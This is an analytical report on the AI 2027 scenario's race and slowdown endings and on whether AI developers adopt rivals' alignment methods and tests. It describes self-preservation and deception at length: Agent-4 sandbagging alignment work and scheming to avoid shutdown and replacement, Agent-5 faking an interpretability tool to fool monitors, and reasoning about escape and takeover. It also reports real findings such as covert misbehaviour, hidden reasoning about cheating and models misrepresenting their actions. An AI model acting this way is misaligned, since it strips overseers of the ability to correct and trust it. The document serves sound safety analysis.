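Agent-3 makes some effort to align its successor, Agent-4, but fails. *AI 2027* gives two reasons, the same ones for which OpenBrain's human staff had already failed. Agent-3 can't judge well enough whether an alignment method has worked, and the company's decision-makers won't give up enough capability or performance for safety. Human reviewers can't make up for Agent-3's poor judgment because they need several days to check what it does in one.

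Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part is meant to make it honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training can't distinguish honest claims from claims that merely appear honest. Agent-4 comes to want to advance AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It understands that OpenBrain wants something else and is willing to deceive the company.

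Agent-4 still does most of its assigned alignment research properly, and does poor work only on the small fraction that it expects would solve alignment or expose its scheming. A manager who counted completed alignment studies would therefore see an excellent record. Agent-4 also holds back capabilities research that would lead to its replacement, because it wants to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.

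OpenBrain's researchers find three signs of trouble. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Experiments on models made misaligned on purpose show that OpenBrain's methods cannot reliably detect or remove scheming.

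None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming. The probes often give false alarms, and the experiments show only that OpenBrain would probably miss scheming if it occurred. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. But DeepCent is only two months behind, partly because China stole an earlier OpenBrain model, and OpenBrain's leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead.

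After a whistleblower goes to the press, the US government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain. The chief executive offers the committee a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

### The race ending

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4, and events then go as follows:

1. OpenBrain changes the Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned and is now more careful.
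2. Agent-4 works out how to align Agent-5 to itself. It starts with as little understanding of AI goals as people have, but it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. OpenBrain has about ten specialists in aligning superhuman AI, helped by copies of Agent-3 whose judgment they can't trust.
3. Agent-4 simplifies the task by giving Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. It can do most of the research openly, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 takes much the same research as aligning it to the Spec.
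4. In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. The older models that monitor it are either much weaker or on its side. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading AI systems' thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.
5. China, now three months behind, offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. December is probably the last month in which people could still have kept control.
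6. During 2028, Agent-5 takes over much of the work of government and the economy. In 2029, the American and Chinese AI systems, both misaligned, agree on a joint successor that people believe will keep the peace. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In this ending, AI-assisted alignment works very well for Agent-4 but not for OpenBrain. Agent-4 learns in weeks how to give a more capable system the goal Agent-4 has chosen, which OpenBrain never managed to do with its own systems. OpenBrain could have assigned far more of Agent-4's labor to alignment without becoming safer, because Agent-4 would still have withheld the results that mattered. Assigning a larger share of AI labor to safety helps only if the AI systems doing the work don't sabotage it.

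### The slowdown ending

The second ending begins with the same evidence and another 6–4 committee vote, but this time to slow down, which requires only two members to change sides.

OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. All of them claim the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict one another when the researchers ask about details.

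The researchers use an AI lie detector and discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read the internal workings of AI models and has hidden this from them. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to using Agent-3 and other older models.

The team then builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in English. They don't train this reasoning to look good, since that could teach the model to disguise its thoughts. They also reword the reasoning to make it harder for the model to pass on hidden messages. For large tasks, they use separate copies of the model to make, explain and carry out plans.

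Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same as Agent-4's, but people can read its thoughts and would notice any serious plotting. They can also see exactly how its goals differ from the ones they intended.

This lets the team improve the training by trial and error. Researchers train a model one way, read its reasoning to see which parts of the Spec it has adopted, and try again. Hundreds more alignment researchers join in December. By January 2028 the team has Safer-2, which is aligned, transparent and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-3 follows in February with a more advanced design. People can no longer read its reasoning, but Safer-2 can.

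In April, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. People are again unsure whether to trust the evidence that the new model is safe, because AI systems wrote most of the tests and the safety argument. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, DeepCent suspects that its AI is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It looks for an alignment method that is quick and barely reduces performance, and the Chinese government orders it to use one that doesn't work. The resulting system secretly makes a deal with the American AI Safer-4 that betrays China. Humanity prospers, though a small committee in the United States holds enormous power.

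### How OpenBrain pays for the delay

OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. Its caution therefore delays it by about four months, twice its lead over DeepCent, which catches up by December 2027.

OpenBrain stays in the race because the US government gives it more computing power. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The heads of those companies cooperate in return for a place in the project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, while DeepCent has 10 percent. Because AI systems now do all the research in both countries, brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage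 of computing power.

The takeover also makes it much easier for OpenBrain to devote more resources to alignment. AI 2027 suggests that the company might raise the share of its compute for alignment training from 1 to 40 percent. The table shows the effect if these percentages applied to all of OpenBrain's compute.

| OpenBrain's situation | Compute for alignment | Compute for everything else |
|---|---:|---:|
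| Before the slowdown | 0.2% of the world's total | 19.8% |
| 40% for alignment, without rivals' compute | 8% | 12% |
| 40% for alignment, with rivals' compute | 20% | 30% |

With its rivals' compute, OpenBrain could devote 100 times as much compute to alignment and still have 50 percent more for everything else than it had before. The same increase from its own compute alone would leave barely more for other work than DeepCent's entire 10 percent.

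Even with five times as much compute, OpenBrain regains only a modest lead. In February 2028, Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's model 150-fold, even though American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40 percent. The slowdown ending therefore shows only that a company with a two-month lead might recover after slowing down if its government gave it most of its domestic rivals' computers and sabotaged its foreign rival.

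### The endings against the six conditions

The next table compares the endings using the six conditions that AI-assisted alignment has to meet.

| Condition | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| There is a window | It opens with Agent-3 in spring 2027 and closes by December | OpenBrain extends it to April 2028 by going back to weaker models |
| AI systems can do the research | Yes, but Agent-4 uses the key results for itself | Yes, with Safer-1 and its successors |
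| People can check it | No. Agent-5 fakes the evidence | Yes for Safer-1 and Safer-2, but doubtful by Safer-4 |
| Developers give it enough resources | No. OpenBrain makes only quick fixes | Yes. It brings in hundreds of researchers and much more compute |
| The methods are cheap enough | OpenBrain never pays for any that would work | No. They use up its lead, and the government makes up the loss |
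| Rivals adopt them, or the leader slows down | No. The United States refuses a mutual pause | OpenBrain slows down and absorbs its American rivals, but China uses a method that fails |

AI systems can do the research in both endings. The outcome depends on whether people can check it and whether OpenBrain will accept a slower system. These conditions are connected because people can check Safer-1's work only by giving up most of Agent-4's speed.

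### Which steps the authors argue for

AI 2027 supports its forecast of AI capabilities with trend extrapolations and numerical models. The authors are still very uncertain, and think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Their forecast of alignment has much less support. Lifland said in August 2026 on a podcast episode, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team had no comparable model of alignment and worked out the AI systems' goals on a whiteboard. Their assumption that the systems would be misaligned was probably, for the most part, the view the typical team member already held.

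Agent-4's particular goals are even less certain. Lifland thought the team had given perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the kind of goals it chose for Agent-4. The exact choice is less important because many other goals could also lead an AI system to deceive its developer. But if Agent-4 had been aligned, the race ending could have gone well. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that most of the people they have talked to at leading AI companies expect this outcome and don't think they will need to slow down at all.

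The authors also chose to have Agent-4's scheming discovered, though they think it very plausible that nobody would have caught it. In that case there would have been no vote on whether to slow down, and OpenBrain would have continued at full speed.

The success of the slowdown is the least supported step. AI 2027 estimates how much each model speeds up AI research in general, but gives no separate figure for alignment research. If Safer-1 also speeds up alignment research 20-fold, OpenBrain can do 40 months of research at the human pace in November and December. If the speedup is only fivefold, the same research takes eight months, and OpenBrain finishes far behind DeepCent. AI 2027 also doesn't show that 40 months of research would be enough.

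Lifland said the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which a delay of two or three months was not enough to solve alignment. They couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because it required too much cooperation between countries. He added that all the authors would agree the people in the slowdown ending had too little time to be very confident in their AI systems.

This is one reason the authors say that the slowdown ending is a forecast and not a recommendation. They acknowledge that it makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and needs luck. They think the committee's choice to slow down is better than the choice to race, but they endorse few of the other decisions. Axios reports that they later proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040.

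The slowdown ending might need luck even if each step in it is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four steps has a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened: OpenBrain catches Agent-4, the committee votes to slow down, the government gets the other companies' compute, and the new training method works in time. The chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This isn't the chance of a good outcome, since humanity could also survive in other ways.

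Lifland has since tried a very simple model in which the chance of alignment depends on how well a company's leaders and alignment team make decisions, and on how much compute the company uses for alignment relative to what it would use for capabilities at full speed. He doubts such a model is much use until researchers can estimate which goals a given kind of training is likely to produce.

### Whether an AI system could align its successor

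The race ending requires Agent-4 to align Agent-5 to itself, even though OpenBrain's staff and Agent-3 have both just failed at the same kind of task. The scenario gives some reasons why Agent-4 might succeed. It is more capable than Agent-3 and has far more labor than the human team. It can also choose a simple goal for its successor, while OpenBrain wants its models to adopt a long list of rules and principles. Lifland says the AI systems can do it because they have automated the whole research process.

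However, automation alone doesn't guarantee success. Agent-4 might also be unable to tell whether its alignment method had worked, which is why Agent-3 failed. AI 2027 mentions that a misaligned AI might struggle to align a successor.

If Agent-4 couldn't align its successor to itself, it might try to escape. In the scenario, it stays inside OpenBrain because it has more to gain there. Lifland explained that an escaped AI would have little compute, since the leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, and that people would unite against it if they noticed it spreading. If it stays and people trust it, it can gradually take over the company's decisions and then the government's. But he said that an AI that expected to lose control to its successor would have perhaps the strongest reason to escape. An escape attempt might fail, and it would give people much clearer evidence of misalignment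 than OpenBrain ever gets from Agent-4.

The slowdown ending also assumes that advanced AI can solve much of the alignment problem within months. OpenBrain's researchers learn that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read AI models' thoughts, and that people can partly understand its discoveries. The two endings therefore differ much less in how hard alignment is than in who gets to use the results. If alignment is much harder than both endings assume, Agent-4 may fail to control Agent-5, but a few months' delay won't save OpenBrain either.

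The team's method for building Safer-1 also has a weak point. Unaided humans can't keep up with AI research by this stage, so the team has Agent-4 help train its own replacement and thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. Agent-4 would have good reason to sabotage this work, and the scenario doesn't explain in detail how the team makes sure that it hasn't.

### The price of readable reasoning

A forum post, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, criticizes the assumption that an AI can reason in readable English and still be a superhuman researcher. It uses data up to October 2025 to argue that such models will reach their limits before they can replace the best programmers.

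The argument relies on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The AI 2027 forecast requires a superhuman programmer to complete tasks of at least a month, or 160 working hours, 80 percent of the time. The critic estimates that such a system could complete tasks of about 800 hours half the time, and that training it would take roughly 5,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) as a central estimate. All the posts on Facebook probably contain only about 140 trillion tokens, and the critic considers other non-private sources about as scarce.

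The critic concludes that the first superhuman programmers will probably have a different design, perhaps one that reasons in long strings of numbers that people can't read. OpenBrain would then have to invent another design for Safer-1 that is both readable and powerful, and nobody knows whether one exists.

METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models grew nearly twice as fast from October 2025 as before, contrary to the post's expectation that progress would slow down. But faster progress doesn't show that the most capable models will keep reasoning in a way that people can follow. If readable models fall much further behind than the scenario's 20 times versus 70, the alignment tax will be higher.

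AI 2027 also considers the opposite possibility, that the first AI systems to automate AI research may still think mostly in honest English. Companies then wouldn't have to give up a faster design to get a readable one, and people would notice misalignment much more easily. According to AI 2027, the whole story would be more optimistic in that case.

### How events compare with the story so far

By late 2026, only the early part of AI 2027 can be compared with reality. The systems that determine both endings do not appear in the scenario until 2027.

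In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and two to three times as fast by January 2027. AI 2027 assumes that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, normally accounts for about half of all AI progress, and extra compute for the rest. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times as fast and compute grows at its usual rate, total progress is (1 + m) / 2 times as fast.

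METR's estimates imply that AI has raised Anthropic's total pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, which gives an m of about 2.4, close to the scenario's figure for the turn of the year. But METR's plausible range for the acceleration in benchmark scores is 1.3 to 3 times, so m could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.2 if AI still accounted for 80 percent of that acceleration. Naam's data on real work inside OpenAI suggest slower progress than the scenario predicted. AI research is clearly speeding up, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is speeding up fast enough to match the rest of the scenario's timeline.

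The scenario's description of Agent-3 resembles what researchers have found in current systems. In Anthropic's experiments, agents did well on alignment problems with clear scores. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions, the agents wrote poor papers. But Agent-3's weakness is mainly dishonesty, while those agents seemed to lack research judgment more than honesty.

Real companies may also give safety more resources than OpenBrain does before its slowdown. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of July 2026, compared with OpenBrain's 1 percent for alignment training. Anthropic's figure covers a wider range of work, so the real difference is probably smaller.

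Public warnings have come earlier than in the scenario, where people first hear about a dangerous AI in October 2027. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was more visible than anything Agent-4 does before the vote. But the break-in isn't evidence that current systems are scheming like Agent-4, which avoids escaping so that people keep trusting it.

Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop a plan for slowing down, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Choussat and Khoja (2026) report in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the employees' message. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders resist slowing down even after the safety team warns them about Agent-4.

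The main argument against slowing down is that the United States couldn't make sure China was slowing down too, and would therefore have to keep racing. Choussat and Khoja reject this common objection, but OpenBrain's executives make it to the Oversight Committee in the scenario, when DeepCent is two months behind.

The race between American companies has turned out closer than the authors expected. Lifland told AXRP that they gave OpenBrain a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. The gap was narrowing by the time the scenario was published, but changing OpenBrain's lead would have meant rewriting much of the story. He now thinks a close race is more likely, which would mean the companies are racing one another as well as China. A close race would probably also make the rescue in the slowdown ending harder to arrange. Companies level with OpenBrain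 would have more to lose by giving up their compute than the trailing rivals in the story, and each could argue that it should receive everyone else's.

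## Do AI developers adopt their competitors' alignment methods?

AI developers often adopt a competitor's alignment method when it is cheap or improves their own products. There is much less evidence that they adopt methods that only cost money or slow them down.

A careful leader can't make its rivals' systems safe by aligning its own, so it matters whether those rivals adopt its alignment methods. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain learns how to align its models, but its rival DeepCent uses a quick method that fails. One developer's research can protect everyone if its methods spread, but otherwise a rival a few months behind can still build a dangerous system.

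A rival will adopt a method only if it

- knows how the method works, in enough detail to reproduce it;
- can afford it, including any delay or lasting loss of performance;
- can apply it to its own systems, which may have a different design;
- wants to use it.

Publishing a method meets only the first condition.

### Training on human feedback

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better clip in each pair. One model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward for training another model to control the robot or play the game.

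OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its business customers in January 2022. It reported that people preferred the answers of one such model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Among its competitors, Anthropic described its own version in April 2022, DeepMind did so that September, Meta in July 2023 and Alibaba in September 2023.

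The method met all four conditions. It was public, it cost little compared with training a large model, it worked on any chatbot, and customers liked the results. Language models in 2017 were too weak to benefit much, which explains part of the wait before 2022. But most competitors didn't describe using it until after OpenAI had shown that it improved a product.

### Written principles and AI feedback

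In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a training method that replaces many human judgments with a list of written principles, called the constitution. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices replace human ratings in reinforcement learning.

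A year later, Google's first report on its Gemini models described a method loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, with Google's own content policies as the constitution. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported using Constitutional AI for DeepSeek-V3 on questions with no checkable answer, with the model's own votes as feedback.

Companies can develop similar alignment methods independently. OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 described using a model to grade answers against a written rubric, a method OpenAI may well have developed on its own.

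Constitutional AI also had commercial advantages. Anthropic found that models trained with it were less evasive when they declined requests, and AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback. DeepSeek credited the method with better results on subjective evaluations. But a company can adopt the method without adopting Anthropic's principles, and could use it to make a model more agreeable to users. Wide adoption therefore doesn't show that developers share the method's original purpose.

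### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI published deliberative alignment in December 2024. The method teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to think about them before it answers. OpenAI first collects examples in which a model reasons from the relevant rules. It then trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model has to remember the rules. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, using a grader that sees the rules and the final answer but not the reasoning.

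OpenAI says its models became harder to trick into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a version of this training reduced o3's rate of covert misbehavior in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Part of the drop may have come from the model recognizing more often that it was being tested.

These results should appeal to competitors, but there is little public evidence that large rivals use the method. A 2025 study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, about how models handle conflicting principles, still listed Constitutional AI as Anthropic's method and deliberative alignment as OpenAI's. Rivals may have adopted the method without saying so, or they may have been satisfied with their own methods.

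### Petri and other shared tests

Petri, the auditing tool from Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, spread to other organizations within months. Anthropic described an early version in May 2025 and released the tool publicly that October. According to Anthropic's announcement of Petri, the UK's AI Security Institute had used a pre-release version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

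Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published on July 9, shows Meta using Petri, a direct competitor's tool, nine months after its release. Meta turned conflicts and unclear cases in its own behavioral principles into 1,400 scenarios and ran them through Petri. The model broke the principles in 8.9 percent of conflicts that had a clear right answer, compared with 0.7 percent of cases at the edge of a single principle. When the model failed, it most often defended the right answer for much of the conversation and then gave in, usually after accepting a fake authorization.

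Meta also adapted Petri by adding a second judge. The original judge scores how serious a violation is, from 1 to 10, while Meta's recorded only whether one had occurred. On the group of principles Meta calls fidelity, the average severity was only 2.9, but the second judge found a violation in 32 percent of scenarios.

A company can use Petri's results to fix faults that would annoy customers, though Petri doesn't improve a product directly. It is free and works through a model's ordinary interface, so using it doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes tests of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and reports that xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them. A developer that ignores alignment testing may therefore still have to answer for results that others publish.

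Competitors might distrust a test that a rival controls, particularly since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the two best performers in those results. Anthropic had used judges from three companies, including OpenAI and Google. In May 2026 it went further and gave Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral.

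Meta has also used tests that Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed. Its April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes Anthropic's SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can secretly pursue a second goal while doing its assigned task. It also includes Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment, which gives a simulated agent reasons to act against its employer.

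The first Muse Spark scored 47.7 on Agentic Misalignment, a test where lower is better, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Ten weeks later, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1. The test may have revealed a fault that Meta then corrected, which is how shared tests should help. But a model can also learn to recognize a public test. Apollo Research found that the first Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model Apollo had examined before.

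### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) presented Anthropic's results on August 27, the day OpenAI released its own. Both companies relaxed some external safety filters so the tests could run.

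Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An auditing agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model, and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best models on most of the tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. No model was "egregiously misaligned", but every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

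The exchange helped both companies in practical ways. Bowman and colleagues said they had learned about limitations in Claude from OpenAI's tests and had improved their own tools by testing OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) said the approach supports accountability and helps ensure that companies keep testing models in new and difficult scenarios.

But the companies exchanged test results, not training methods. Anthropic couldn't use any test that required access to a model's private reasoning, and its tools didn't work well with the interface for o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The results also couldn't show which training method was better. OpenAI had used deliberative alignment on both o3 and o4-mini, but the auditing agent found o4-mini worse than o3 on many measures.

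### Keeping reasoning readable

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of deception. As with Safer-1 in AI 2027, this monitoring works only if training doesn't teach the model to disguise its thoughts.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said it wanted to avoid training the chain of thought to follow its policies so that it could monitor the model's thinking. In March 2025, it published an experiment that supported this choice, in which a model penalized for thinking about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organizations jointly recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and consider the results in training.

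Developers have adopted the monitoring more clearly than the rule about training. Meta tests how well it can monitor its models, and found that Muse Spark 1.1's visible reasoning differed from its final answer in only 0.7 percent of scenarios about conflicting principles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often the model's reasoning mentions how it will be graded.

DeepSeek made a different choice with its R1 model in January 2025, before the joint recommendation. It rewarded R1 for reasoning in one consistent language because people found this easier to read, even though it slightly reduced performance. But it also judged R1's reasoning for harmful content during training, which creates an incentive for the model to hide its thoughts. OpenAI had tried to avoid creating that incentive.

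Readable reasoning has some commercial value, since it helps users follow an answer and developers find mistakes. It also has not made companies' models less capable so far, because the best available designs already reason in text. If a design with unreadable reasoning becomes much more powerful, as in AI 2027, companies will have to give up capability to keep this safeguard. Their current behavior is weak evidence of whether they would.

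### Whether methods spread because they help sales

If commercial benefit determines which methods spread, we would expect rivals to adopt the methods that improve products and ignore those that only cost money. The cases partly fit this prediction.

| Method | First published | Documented use by competitors | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | June 2017 | Anthropic, April 2022; Meta, July 2023 | Much better answers |
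| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Google, December 2023; DeepSeek, December 2024 | Cheaper training and better answers |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | Little public evidence | Fewer needless refusals |
| Petri | October 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | No direct effect |
| Readable reasoning, kept out of training | September 2024 | Wide use in monitoring, but uneven limits on training | Small benefit so far |

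The first two methods improved products and spread widely. Petri spread without improving products, which suggests that being easy to adopt can be enough for a method to spread. Deliberative alignment improved a product, but there is little sign that other companies adopted it, perhaps because they had good substitutes.

None of these methods puts a heavy burden on the company that uses it, so they don't show whether companies would adopt a competitor's method that did, which is the case that matters most in a race. They are also a biased sample, because methods that only one company ever used are less likely to become well known.

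Pledges to pause development are a better test, because a company could lose its lead by keeping one. Several companies made them, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped theirs. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, which may be an exception if both companies follow through.

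Law can lead developers to copy a competitor's safety practice even when it does little for sales. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, five leading American developers published or expanded safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. But some of these frameworks have no numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear statement of who can stop a release. Companies may comply by adopting the least demanding version of the practice.

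### How far apart the companies are

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their safety practices twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
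|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

If good practices were spreading quickly, the companies with the lowest grades should be catching up, but only Meta improved its overall grade. Four of the eight companies that had a previous grade got a lower one, including three from the bottom half of the table. Every company got a low grade for existential safety, which covers alignment research, monitoring and plans for controlling advanced AI.

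A company's use of a rival's training method is a poor measure of its wider caution. DeepSeek, for example, used Constitutional AI to improve a model but has no published safety framework. Alibaba and Z.ai have none either, and the institute's reviewers criticized Chinese developers for leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance. But they found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that Z.ai had built some safety research into its products.

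xAI's public documents use many of the same categories as its competitors'. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers loss of control and malicious use, and tests the model's abilities in weapons-related science, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The institute nevertheless found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Companies can copy the headings of a safety report more easily than the power to stop a product.

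The grades partly measure transparency. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so they may do safety work that the reviewers couldn't see. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and another is support for a public statement on superintelligence. Mistral told reporters that the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The index is therefore better evidence that companies' public commitments differ than that their private methods are diverging.

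### What stops a method from spreading

Secrecy is the most basic obstacle to adopting a competitor's alignment methods. Bowman and colleagues said that much of the work on testing alignment takes place inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. Even a published description of a method may leave out the training data and the many small decisions that made it work. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding its models' raw reasoning from users, and Anthropic could not examine that reasoning in 2025 because it was hidden.

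Security gives companies a better reason to withhold details. Meta doesn't describe all its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, because the details would help people get around them. Publishing a test can also make it less useful. Meta found that awareness of being tested changed the first Muse Spark's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, mostly external ones with publicly available materials. Researchers can partly address this by making tests more realistic. When Anthropic did this with Petri's scenarios, the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were in a test fell by a median of 47 percent.

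Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing alignment methods than to agreeing to use them. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. A company can publish a paper without any agreement, but if several companies promised one another to use a method that delays their products, a regulator might see an agreement to limit supply. A 2021 article on AI and antitrust by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examines the tension between competition law and cooperation among AI developers, and ways to reduce it. Even if such an agreement were lawful, uncertainty about its legality could discourage companies from making one.

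Some methods also depend on how a developer builds or releases its systems. A tool trained to detect deception in one model's internal activity won't work on another model until researchers retrain it. Monitoring a chain of thought requires a model that reasons in text. A company that releases its models for download, as Mistral and DeepSeek do, can't monitor copies running on other people's computers. A leading developer's monitoring system may be useless to these companies even if it is free, while a better training method could still help.

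### Whether publication and job changes are enough

An optimist can answer that developers lose little by sharing safety methods. A method still works for its inventor after a rival adopts it, and the inventor benefits if the rival avoids a catastrophe. Companies have published every method in the table, often in enough detail for others to build on.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, later helped found Anthropic. Their co-author Jan Leike worked on it at DeepMind, then moved to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. People like them know which details matter and which experiments failed, information that papers often leave out.

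This reply is strong for the leading American companies, because they recruit from one another. It is weaker for Chinese developers, and it may become weaker everywhere as AI agents do more of the research. A departing employee can remember what her team learned, but not what thousands of agents tried and recorded in the company's private files.

A developer's incentive to share a method also tends to conflict with its rivals' incentive to adopt it. If a method makes products better, rivals want it, but its developer has a commercial reason to keep it secret. If it only makes systems safer, the developer loses little by publishing it, but rivals have less reason to spend time or money using it. Publication therefore does the most to spread methods that take little money or effort to use, and the least to spread those that require a long delay.

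Even willing rivals need time to adopt a method. Suppose a leader publishes a method six months before it builds a dangerous system, and its nearest rival is three months behind. The rival then has nine months to adopt the method before it builds a similarly dangerous system. Meta's report came nine months after Petri's release, while Google's report on its version of Constitutional AI came after 12 months. If the leader discovers the method only in the last three months before it builds the system, the rival has at most six months.

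The real delays may have been shorter, because companies can use a method long before they describe it in public. AI agents should also speed up the engineering, so a rival might adapt a published method within days if its managers were willing to accept the alignment tax.

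## Will developers slow down long enough to use AI labor for alignment?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work on new models in 2026 and accepted some competitive disadvantage. But each pause lasted only days or weeks, and most of the work they have described doing in that time was on security rather than alignment.

### Why faster research still leaves a need to wait

Carlsmith defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. The developer's safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. To avoid disaster, the developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Of Carlsmith's three security factors, safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and capability restraint keeps the developer from going past it.

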